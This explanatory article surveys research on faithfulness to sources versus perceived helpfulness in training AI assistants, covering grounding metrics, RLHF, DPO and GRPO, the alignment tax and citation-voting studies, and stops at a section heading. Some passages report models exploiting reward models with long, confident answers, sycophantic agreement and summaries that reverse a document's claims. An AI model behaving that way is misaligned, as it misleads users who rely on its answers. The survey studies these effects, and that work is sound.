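# Faithfulness to sources and perceived helpfulness in the training of AI assistants

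## What grounding and helpfulness mean, and how each is trained

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece according to probabilities it learned in training. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage plausibly, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People often give the assistant material along with their question, such as a contract or a batch of search results. Developers want the answer to state only what that material supports, a property researchers call grounding or faithfulness. They also want people to like the answer, and people tend to like answers that are fluent, confident and complete. Researchers disagree about whether training for one of these aims damages the other.

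A small example contains most of the difficulty. A warranty covers a device for 24 months and does not mention batteries. The owner gives the warranty to an assistant and asks, "My battery is covered for two years, right?" The assistant could answer in at least four ways:

- A confident yes: "Yes, your battery is covered for two years. The warranty runs for 24 months (Coverage clause)."
- A plain statement: "The document does not mention batteries."
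- A flagged answer: "The document does not mention batteries. From general knowledge, and not from your warranty, many manufacturers cover batteries for a shorter time than the device."
- A partial answer: "The warranty covers the device for 24 months. It does not specify whether that includes the battery."

The plain statement and the partial answer are grounded because the owner can check every claim in them against the warranty. The confident yes is ungrounded. It cites a real clause that gives a 24-month term for the device, but the warranty doesn't specify whether the device includes the battery. The flagged answer states where its second sentence comes from, but the warranty doesn't support that sentence, so on a strict definition the whole answer is ungrounded.

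*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) offers finer labels for such cases. A sentence that follows from the source is explicitly supported if the source contains an equivalent statement and implicitly supported if it does not. A sentence supported only by outside knowledge is labeled "out-dependent" rather than treated as fabrication. The flagged answer's second sentence is out-dependent. The claim about the battery is harder to label because it is implicitly supported if "device" includes the battery and unsupported if it does not.

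A hurried reader might prefer the confident yes, because it answers the question in one word, includes a citation, and agrees with what the owner already believed. (Agreement beyond what the evidence warrants is called sycophancy.) The plain statement is an abstention, and it leaves the owner knowing little more than before. The partial answer at least gives the term and identifies what the owner still needs to ask the manufacturer.

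Helpfulness is harder to define than grounding. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria for an assistant, and asked that a helpful assistant make a clear attempt to answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible. In 2022, Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), criticise that choice as a source of inconsistent standards, and cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In practice, training uses helpfulness preferences, which are judgments by a person, or by a language model used in place of one, that one answer serves the user better than another.

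### Grounded is not the same as true

Factuality is whether claims are true of the world, regardless of what the supplied sources contain. If the manufacturer's full terms, which the owner never supplied, do cover batteries for two years, the confident yes is true but still ungrounded. The partial answer would be grounded but false if the real term were 12 months and the supplied copy had a misprint.

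*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding with 1,719 prompts, each containing a document, a request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. A model must not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. An answer that repeats a mistake in the document therefore passes, and one that silently corrects it fails.

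Models can stay faithful to sources that contradict real-world facts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared 32,832 matched outputs in which models turned factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of structured data into sentences. On a five-point faithfulness scale, outputs from counterfactual data scored 0.049 points lower than those from factual data, and outputs from fictional data scored 0.030 points lower. A second judge model, which the researchers trusted less, scored the counterfactual outputs 0.177 points lower. These differences are all small, but turning a few data entries into sentences is easier than answering from a long document while a user presses for a different answer.

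The reverse case, a true claim that the source lacks, is hard to label. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares two rules. The first marks an answer as a hallucination if the reference fails to support any claim in it. The second does so only if a claim is untrue or contradicts the reference. The rules agree on a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer, but they disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference omits. If manufacturers do tend to cover batteries for less time, the flagged answer is an error under the first rule and acceptable under the second. The word "hallucination" is used for both unsupported and untrue claims, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classifications in use.

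Grounding also depends on which evidence the model was given. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions from company records, counts an answer as faithful but incorrect if it acknowledges missing evidence when the question was answerable. For example, if a search tool retrieved only the first page of the warranty and the battery terms were on the third, "The pages I have do not mention batteries" would be faithful but would not answer the owner's question.

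Test scores show that grounding and answering factual questions from memory are separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory (76.4% versus 63.2%) but lower on grounding (69.0% versus 74.2%).

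### How researchers score grounding

The usual method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen source. The score is the factual precision of the answer:

factual precision = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Splitting is necessary because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote, Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences contained both kinds. When human annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia, ChatGPT's precision was 58%. PerplexityAI's was 71.5%, even though it had a search engine and could have copied the right page. Language models can now do both the splitting and the checking, and *OpenFActScore* (2025),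 an open-source version, keeps the same two steps.

A known weakness of precision is that an answer can score higher by containing less. Some researchers therefore add a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with K, the number a good answer should contain. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives the example of an answer with 14 claims and a precision of 0.43, which means that the source supports six of them. With K set at 7, recall is six sevenths, and the combined score (F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.57.

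Applied to the warranty, with two supported claims as the target, the measures come out as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Every claim supported? | F1 with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| Plain statement | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Flagged answer | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| Partial answer | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |

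The confident yes and the flagged answer score the same on every measure, although the first misleads the owner and the second warns them. The flag doesn't affect a count of supported claims. The count also gives every claim equal weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. The confident yes therefore gets half marks on a question about the battery because its remark about 24 months is true. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, but people could easily dispute it in the battery example.

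The FACTS benchmark is stricter because a single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. Jacovi and colleagues first disqualify any answer that does not address the request, so that models cannot pass with empty replies. In one of their examples, a user asks why revenue fell and gets the grounded but useless reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3".

Both approaches rely on a judge, now usually a language model. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints its judge's prompt. A sentence counts as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and the judge must choose "not faithful" when in doubt. Under that instruction, the claim about the battery should fail. Judges do not always apply such rules well. When Jacovi and colleagues tested three judge models against human labels, the judges still accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers,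 even with the best prompt for each. The later version of the benchmark replaced the judges, partly for this reason.

A text can also mislead when every claim in it is supported. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about the name Dick Hanley that scores 100% precision because Wikipedia supports every fact in it. The paragraph as a whole is misleading, but the method misses this because it checks each fact alone and ignores which person it belongs to. The partial answer would have a similar flaw without its second sentence. "The warranty covers the device for 24 months" is fully supported, but most people who had asked about the battery would take it as a yes.

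### The training methods

Developers can train for grounding and for preference with the same methods, but the example answers, comparisons or scores come from different places.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers to a collection of questions. As in the first training, it raises the probability that the model gives to each next piece of the example's text, but only the answer counts, not the question. To teach grounding, developers write example answers that stay within a document, such as the partial answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

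Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A preference pair records a question, two answers, and which answer the annotator chose. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a pair from a public dataset in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the longer, hedged reply, but that reply also had the up-to-date name, so one cannot tell from this pair alone whether the hedge helped or hurt.

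A reward model turns many such pairs into a score for any new answer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training fits those numbers to the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The model predicts that annotators will prefer an answer in 50% of comparisons if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Suppose hurried annotators compared the warranty answers, and the fitted rewards (invented here) were 2 for the confident yes, 1 each for the flagged and partial answers, and 0 for the plain statement. The model then predicts that 73% of such comparisons favour the confident yes over the partial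 answer. The formula doesn't refer to the warranty, so support from the source affects the reward only to the extent that it affected the annotators' choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the assistant against that reward model. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this exploits the reward model's errors; Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well and help no more than before. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced:

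objective = average reward − β × drift from the starting model

The drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its own answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for it. Liu and colleagues and Lambert both derive the best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward ÷ β). If the starting model gives the partial answer four times as often as the confident yes, then with β at 1 and the invented rewards above, the confident yes rises from 20% to 40% of the two answers' combined total. With β at 0.1, its odds grow about 22,000-fold, and the assistant almost always chooses it over the partial answer, even though annotators preferred it only 73% of the time.

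Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The solution above can be rearranged to give an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. DPO substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the shared term cancels, and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and it pushes hardest when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

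Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to one question, and a reward model or an automatic check scores each one, so factual precision can serve as the reward. The training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. For the four warranty answers, factual precision gives a signal of −1 to the confident yes and the flagged answer (precision 0.5) and +1 to the plain statement and the partial answer (precision 1). The invented preference rewards give +1.41 to the confident yes, −1.41 to the plain statement, and 0 to the other two. GRPO therefore makes the confident yes less probable when the reward is factual precision and more probable when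 it is preference.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from cases like this. The first is that the two aims conflict in training itself, so that improving one tends to reduce the other, an example of what the field calls an alignment tax. The second is that the conflict comes from how developers measure preference, because quick comparisons favour confident claims that nobody has checked. The third is that better rewards remove the conflict by giving credit for support from sources and usefulness together.

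## The view that the two aims conflict in training

The argument that the two aims conflict in training starts with the example answers that a model imitates. A grounded example contains a question, a passage, and an answer based entirely on the passage. A typical instruction-following example contains a request, such as "Suggest names for a bakery", but no passage, so the answer has to come from memory or invention. Grounded examples therefore teach a model to draw on the text it is given, while instruction examples teach it to add material of its own. A model that learns one habit and then practises only the other should get worse at the first. An assistant that has just learned to write rich, detailed answers will tend to bring up batteries when answering a question about a warranty that doesn't mention them. Its other answers will tend to become short and dull if it has just learned to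 copy phrases out of warranties.

### What "alignment tax" has meant

In 2021, before anyone had measured this particular loss, Askell and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for any ability that a model loses when developers make it more helpful, honest and harmless. They reported that modest interventions did not reduce the performance of large models. In 2022, however, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found such losses when they trained InstructGPT with RLHF. It scored lower than GPT-3, the model it started from, on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a supplied passage. Mixing some of the original training text back into the RLHF stage greatly reduced the losses.

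The same work contains evidence against a conflict. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). Training on human preferences improved grounding even though it lowered some reading-comprehension scores.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, uses "alignment tax" to mean a loss of variety in a model's answers. Liu put 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to an aligned model and sampled ten answers to each. On 40% of the questions, one method of grouping answers by meaning put all ten in the same group, and a second method did so on 79%. Liu also compared two versions of Qwen3-14B and found this collapse on 1.0% of questions before alignment training and 28.5% after it. Other aligned models collapsed much less often, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for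 Mistral-7B. A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree, but on the affected questions this method did no better than chance. TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so the tax Liu describes is not a loss of grounding.

### An experiment in both orders

The most direct evidence for this view is an early result on small models. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled two collections of training data. The first had about 257,000 instruction-following examples from public sources such as ShareGPT, a set of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers excluded examples that came with a passage, to keep the two collections distinct. The second collection had three grounded datasets: factual questions whose answers the model should extract word for word from retrieved passages,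 questions it should answer in its own sentences, and news articles to summarise. The prompts for all three told the model not to add information from outside the passages.

Wu and colleagues measured instruction following by having GPT-4 rate answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 10, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For faithfulness on extractive tasks, an answer scored 1 if its exact words appeared in the passages and 0 otherwise. On abstractive tasks, where the model uses its own wording, a classifier scored each sentence of the answer by how well the most supportive passage sentence backed it up.

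The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the grounded data and then on the instruction data. The second stage raised instruction following from 0.30 to 0.74 but cut faithfulness on the abstractive tasks from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness on the extractive tasks fell much less. Overlap with the reference answers hardly changed (0.34 to 0.32), so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

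One of their examples is a set of directions for drawing a spider web. After grounded training, the model summarised them as drawing a cross on paper and then a fuzzy ball with eight legs, which is faithful but leaves out most of the web. After instruction training, the model replied that this was a simple, easy tutorial and "a great way to practice your drawing skills". The second reply is less grounded than the first and also less useful to anyone who wants to draw a spider web.

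To test the reverse order, Wu and colleagues took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had trained on ShareGPT conversations, and trained it on the grounded data. Faithfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on abstractive tasks and from 0.10 to 0.92 on extractive ones, but instruction following fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

### How much of this is length?

The difference in answer length between the two collections might by itself produce both losses. The instruction answers averaged 305 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the averages for the grounded datasets were 6, 23 and 76. A model that learns to write longer answers has more chances to say something unsupported, while one that learns to answer in six tokens will disappoint a judge who wants detail.

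Wu and colleagues looked separately at two groups of abstractive answers written after instruction training: those no longer than the reference answer and those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and further in the longer one. This does not fully control for length, because it measures each answer's length against the reference answer rather than the model's own answer before that training.

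For the other direction, they kept only the open-ended requests on which Vicuna's answer had changed little in length after grounded training. Instruction following fell by 22.0% on these, compared with 36.8% without the filter, so the drop is roughly two fifths smaller when length stays about the same. The rest could be a real loss of ability or a change of style. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as helpfulness and accuracy. Asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy, downy creature that waddles around with its mother. The version with grounded training wrote that it is a young duck without its full adult plumage. Both sentences do what the user asked, but the second reads like a dictionary entry, and a judge looking for creativity would probably mark it down.

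### Why instruction training might weaken reliance on the prompt

Other research on the training process gives this view a mechanism that doesn't depend on length. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how far models followed a supplied passage that contradicted what they had learned earlier. During instruction training, this reliance first rose and then fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving. The pattern appeared with three instruction datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia model families.

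Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on the passage dropped even when they trained only on the examples in one dataset that had a passage, so a shortage of such examples doesn't fully explain the drop. They attribute it to examples where the passage merely repeats something the model already knows. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples that it can't answer without the passage, so it learns to use passages. It can then reduce its error on the other examples by drawing on memory, which shifts its attention away from the passage. For example, if most of the warranties in a training set had the usual terms, a model could do well by remembering what warranties usually contain.

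This suggests filtering out the redundant examples or adding ones in which the passage contradicts common knowledge. Goyal and colleagues found that the added examples helped only on tasks of the same type. Adding question-and-answer pairs with swapped names, for instance, improved question answering but did not help with other conflicts between the passage and the model's memory.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that models may keep the ability to use the prompt after instruction training. They hid a sentence in long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open models they tested made more errors after instruction training than before. Errors fell when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that distinguish the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered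 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

A model's attention weights set how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one, and with the chat template in place these weights shifted from the user's text towards the assistant's own. When Wang and colleagues manually shifted the weights back, recall rose to 93.8%, although scores on a harder reading test fell slightly. They suggest that the models learned this bias from training conversations that the models could continue without consulting the user's text. If so, "erodes" is too strong a word for the effect of instruction data here, because the skill remains and the chat format suppresses it.

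In *FLAME* (2024), Lin and colleagues proposed another mechanism for the conflict, though it concerns factuality rather than grounding. Human-written example answers often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, and imitating them teaches it to state things it has not learned. Reward models also tend to favour longer and more detailed answers, which encourages more false claims. Later work addresses this by adding factuality to the reward.

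### RESET

Wu and colleagues did not conclude that developers must choose between the two aims. The simplest remedy is to train on both collections together, with the smaller datasets repeated so that each contributes the same number of examples. They then improve the mixed model with a method called RESET (rejection sampling for continued self-instruction tuning), which works as follows:

1. Sample. The mixed model answers a random subset of its training questions several times. Each round varies one setting that controls how random the wording is, and produces seven answers to each question.
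2. Score. Automatic judges rate every answer with the measures described above.
3. Keep the best. Only the top-scoring answer to each question survives.
4. Fine-tune. The mixed model trains on the surviving answers for a single pass, at a lower learning rate.

The scoring formula is:

score = s_task + 2 × (I_instr × s_instr + I_faith × s_faith)

Here s_task is the task performance score, s_instr is the instruction-following score and s_faith is the faithfulness score. I_instr is 1 for questions from the instruction collection and 0 otherwise, and I_faith is 1 for questions from the grounded collection and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose two answers to a grounded question score 0.4 and 0.6 on the task and 0.9 and 0.7 on faithfulness. The totals are 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 and 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0, so RESET keeps the first answer, which is more faithful but matches the reference less well.

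The standard version keeps 8,000 answers. A second version, RESET-S, samples twice as many answers per question, uses the weaker ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to judge instruction following, and keeps only 2,000. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B.

| Further training | Faithfulness, abstractive | Faithfulness, extractive | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
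| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both collections mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Wu and colleagues take the last row as strong evidence that data quality matters more than quantity. But they changed the sampling, the judge and the amount of data at once, so the experiment cannot show which change helped.

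These results rule out a strict version of the view, in which a model can gain on one aim only by losing on the other. RESET-S is more faithful than the model trained on grounded data alone, and its instruction following is within 0.02 of the original Vicuna's. Plain mixing had already recovered most of the instruction following, raising it from 0.49 to 0.75 while lowering abstractive faithfulness by only 0.02. A defender of the view can reply that mixing works because the model keeps seeing grounded examples, and that instruction data alone would still weaken its faithfulness. That is a fair reply, but it shows a risk in training on one aim at a time rather than a conflict between the two.

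The experiment also leaves out the hardest case, in which a single answer has to serve both aims. GPT-4 rated only the answers to open-ended requests, and the faithfulness measures covered only the answers to questions with passages. RESET's formula keeps the same separation, because one of the two I terms is 0 for any question. The results show that one model can write lively descriptions of ducks and also extract phrases from passages, but not whether it can tell the owner, in a way the owner would like, that the warranty doesn't mention batteries.

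### Weak points in the evidence

The measures of faithfulness reward copying. On the extractive tasks, any phrase from the passages gets full marks, whether or not it answers the question. If the owner of the device asked how long the battery is covered, "24 months" would score 1 because those words are in the warranty, while "The document does not mention batteries" would score 0 because that sentence is not. The training data would not have taught the model to abstain either, since Wu and colleagues kept only extractive questions whose answers appeared in at least one passage. Vicuna's starting score of 0.10 is also suspect, because a chat model that answers correctly in its own full sentence fails the test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the later gain came from learning to follow their format.

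The abstractive measure is less strict, but a sentence copied from the source should still score very well on it. This matters for RESET because it uses the measure both to choose training examples and to grade the trained model. Wu and colleagues tested the model on three datasets it had not trained on, which guards against memorised questions but not against answers tailored to the measure. They list this among their limitations, along with the lack of human ratings.

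The grounded collection is also not very representative of the answers developers want from a grounded assistant. Its answers are mostly fragments and short summaries. An answer like the partial one in the warranty example, which gives the relevant term and explains what the document leaves open, would be unusual in it. Training on fuller grounded answers might weaken instruction following less, and the experiment can't rule that out.

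*Listen to the Context* (2025) suggests that poorly grounded training examples can do more damage to faithfulness than open-ended ones. It examined ClimateGPT, a model for climate questions that was less faithful to its sources than Llama 2 Chat, a general-purpose assistant. In ClimateGPT's training data, the supplied passages supported only 52% of the claims in the supposedly grounded answers written by experts, because the annotators had attached passages only for the most important claims. For a set of open-ended answers by non-experts, the figure was 43%. The researchers then retrained the model without various parts of the data. If open-ended examples without sources erode grounding, removing them should have raised the share of supported claims, but it had no significant effect.

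### Newer models

Wu and colleagues used two models from 2023, and they call it speculative to extend their findings to other models. No one appears to have repeated the experiment in both orders on models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies test parts of it.

The study closest to testing this view is *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, in which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models on the same 29,000 examples, including relevant passages for only one model in each pair. When the test questions came with passages, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average than their counterparts. Without passages, they scored lower, which fits the idea that each kind of data teaches its own habit. The attention weights also differed. While writing answers, the model trained with passages gave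 most attention to the passage for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% for the other model.

The losses in this study were small, however. On seven general tests of language understanding, the grounded version of Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 and the other version 68.2. Sending each question to whichever model suited it gave a score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the best single model trained on a mixture. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and did not ask people or a judge model which answers were more helpful.

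*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) adds some support for the view. It tested models on prompts that contradicted what they had learned, both before and after instruction training. The models were generally at least as likely to follow the prompt before this training as after it, though Qwen3-8B was a notable exception.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 model versions to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other a claim it would reject. Every aligned model reported the rejected claims faithfully less often than the accepted ones, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points, and some summaries stated the opposite of the document without saying so. This is strong evidence that training after the first stage can damage grounding. But it doesn't show that grounding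 competes with helpfulness, because Zahraei and colleagues trace the damage to safety training and to the model's own beliefs, and a summary that reverses a document's claim doesn't help the user who asked for it.

The most direct evidence against a conflict comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They gave models the same question with two versions of a passage, one containing the answer and one missing the key information. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in the first case and abstention in the second. On questions that require several facts, training raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B handled both versions correctly from 30% to 61%.

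Zhang and colleagues found no sign that grounded training damaged instruction following. Scores rose slightly on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Llama 3.1 8B went from 76.9 to 77.8, Llama 3.2 3B from 73.0 to 74.8, and Qwen3-4B from 82.8 to 83.6. One possible reason is that GRPO scores answers the model writes itself, so the model does not have to imitate the clipped style of a grounded dataset. But IFEval does not measure whether people like an answer, so a model could respect every word limit and still write the duck sentence that Wu and colleagues' judge would have marked down.

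Zhang and colleagues did find a trade-off within grounding itself. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 18% of the unanswerable versions after training, down from 57%, but it also declined 10.6% of the answerable ones, up from 6.5%. Training on more answerable examples led models to answer without support, while training on more unanswerable ones led them to abstain when the passage contained the answer. An owner whose warranty did cover the battery would find "The document does not say" unhelpful, even though it might sound careful.

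## The view that the conflict comes from how preference is measured

On the second view, the conflict comes from the difference between what people want and what they pick in a quick comparison. The owner of the device, having read the warranty, would probably not choose the confident yes that appeals to a hurried rater. The argument has four steps:

1. People want answers that the sources support.
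2. When they compare answers, they seldom check for that support.
3. Their votes therefore reward signs of support, such as citations, length, detail and a confident tone.
4. Training on those votes teaches a model to produce the signs, whether or not the support is there.

Surveys, browsing records and votes can test the first three steps, which are empirical claims about people. The fourth is partly mathematical, because RLHF and DPO both make whatever wins votes more common. Only experiments can show how large this effect is and whether sources end up supporting the model's claims less often, since a model could learn both to add more citations and to get them right.

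If the view is correct, developers can keep their training methods and change what the raters see, or correct the votes afterwards.

### What people want and what they check

There is reasonable evidence that people want sources for at least some claims. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 participants pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Participants chose medical sentences over every other category, and over vaguely worded sentences 75.9% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers in 61.9% of comparisons, but sentences containing people's names in only 51.7%, barely above chance. These results don't show whether people would accept a duller answer to get a citation.

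The evidence that people rarely check sources is stronger. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google results. In a workplace survey reported in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in an assistant's answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants used several chat assistants. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was still high, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

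In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high stakes prompt them to double-check an assistant's answer.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether readers check an answer, because they may already know it or look it up elsewhere. These studies also describe ordinary users, and a paid rater with instructions and enough time might be more careful. But ordinary users cast many of the votes that researchers now study.

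### An early result from search assistants

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four search assistants. The 34 annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, before judging its citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. The last column gives the similarity in wording between the answers and the cited pages, measured by BLEU.

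| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility | Similarity to cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Citation precision and perceived utility had an almost perfect inverse correlation (−0.96). But the correlation was calculated from the averages of four systems, whose utility ratings differed by at most 0.28 points, so almost any other difference between Bing Chat and YouChat could have produced it.

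Liu and colleagues suspected that close copying was the cause. A sentence copied from a web page is nearly always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. One query was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied from them, so its answer was accurately cited but irrelevant.

If copying is the explanation, this study supports the measurement view less than the correlation suggests. An annotator who marks down an irrelevant answer has judged it correctly, even without opening a source. YouChat's scores don't fit the third step well either. It received the highest ratings although it often gave no citations, so visible citations can't explain those ratings.

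### What the votes in Search Arena reward

Two years later, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provided much more data. Its website let anyone put a question to two anonymous assistants with web search and vote for the better answer. The site offered 13 models, and in seven weeks it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

To find out what the votes rewarded, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. The probability of a win now depends on how strong the two models are in general and also on how the two answers differ in some feature, such as length:

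probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + c × d))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers, d is the difference in the feature between the two answers, and c is the coefficient. A positive c means answers with more of the feature win more often than the models' strengths would predict. Miroyan and colleagues normalised the differences, so one unit of d is a standard-sized gap rather than one extra word or citation. The last column below converts each coefficient into the predicted share of votes for an answer that is one unit ahead when the models are equally strong.

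| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

None of these effects is large for a single vote, but a reward model trained on thousands of votes can learn a small, steady advantage. The last two rows matter most for the argument. Irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning as supporting ones, as one would expect if readers notice citations but don't open them. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

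The last two rows also rest on much less data, only about 800 conversations, because the labelling was expensive. A language model split each answer into claims, compared every claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The "irrelevant" label is broad enough to include pages on a neighbouring topic and claims that depart slightly from what the page says, so a reader could open such a page and still come away satisfied.

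Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and the association could have several other explanations. An answer that makes more claims has more room for citations of every kind, so length could explain part of it. Better search could explain another part. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro model retrieved more material than another and won 63.9% of its comparisons, compared with 57.6% for the other. It also cited more sources, but voters may have preferred the material it found.

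Other results suggest that voters do respond to substance. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often (a coefficient of −0.071). Some of the rejected answers that the researchers inspected were to questions about recent events, for which an encyclopedia article was too broad or out of date, and this may explain the lower win rate.

The researchers also entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, on a general chat site with its inline citations switched off. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well overall, but on factual questions users preferred the version with search, even though they saw no citations. This is evidence against the idea that users reward only the appearance of support. It isn't conclusive, because the answers from the version with search tended to contain exact dates and figures, which can also make an answer look well supported.

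The votes are also noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Chance agreement would be 50%.

### Researchers with access to the sources

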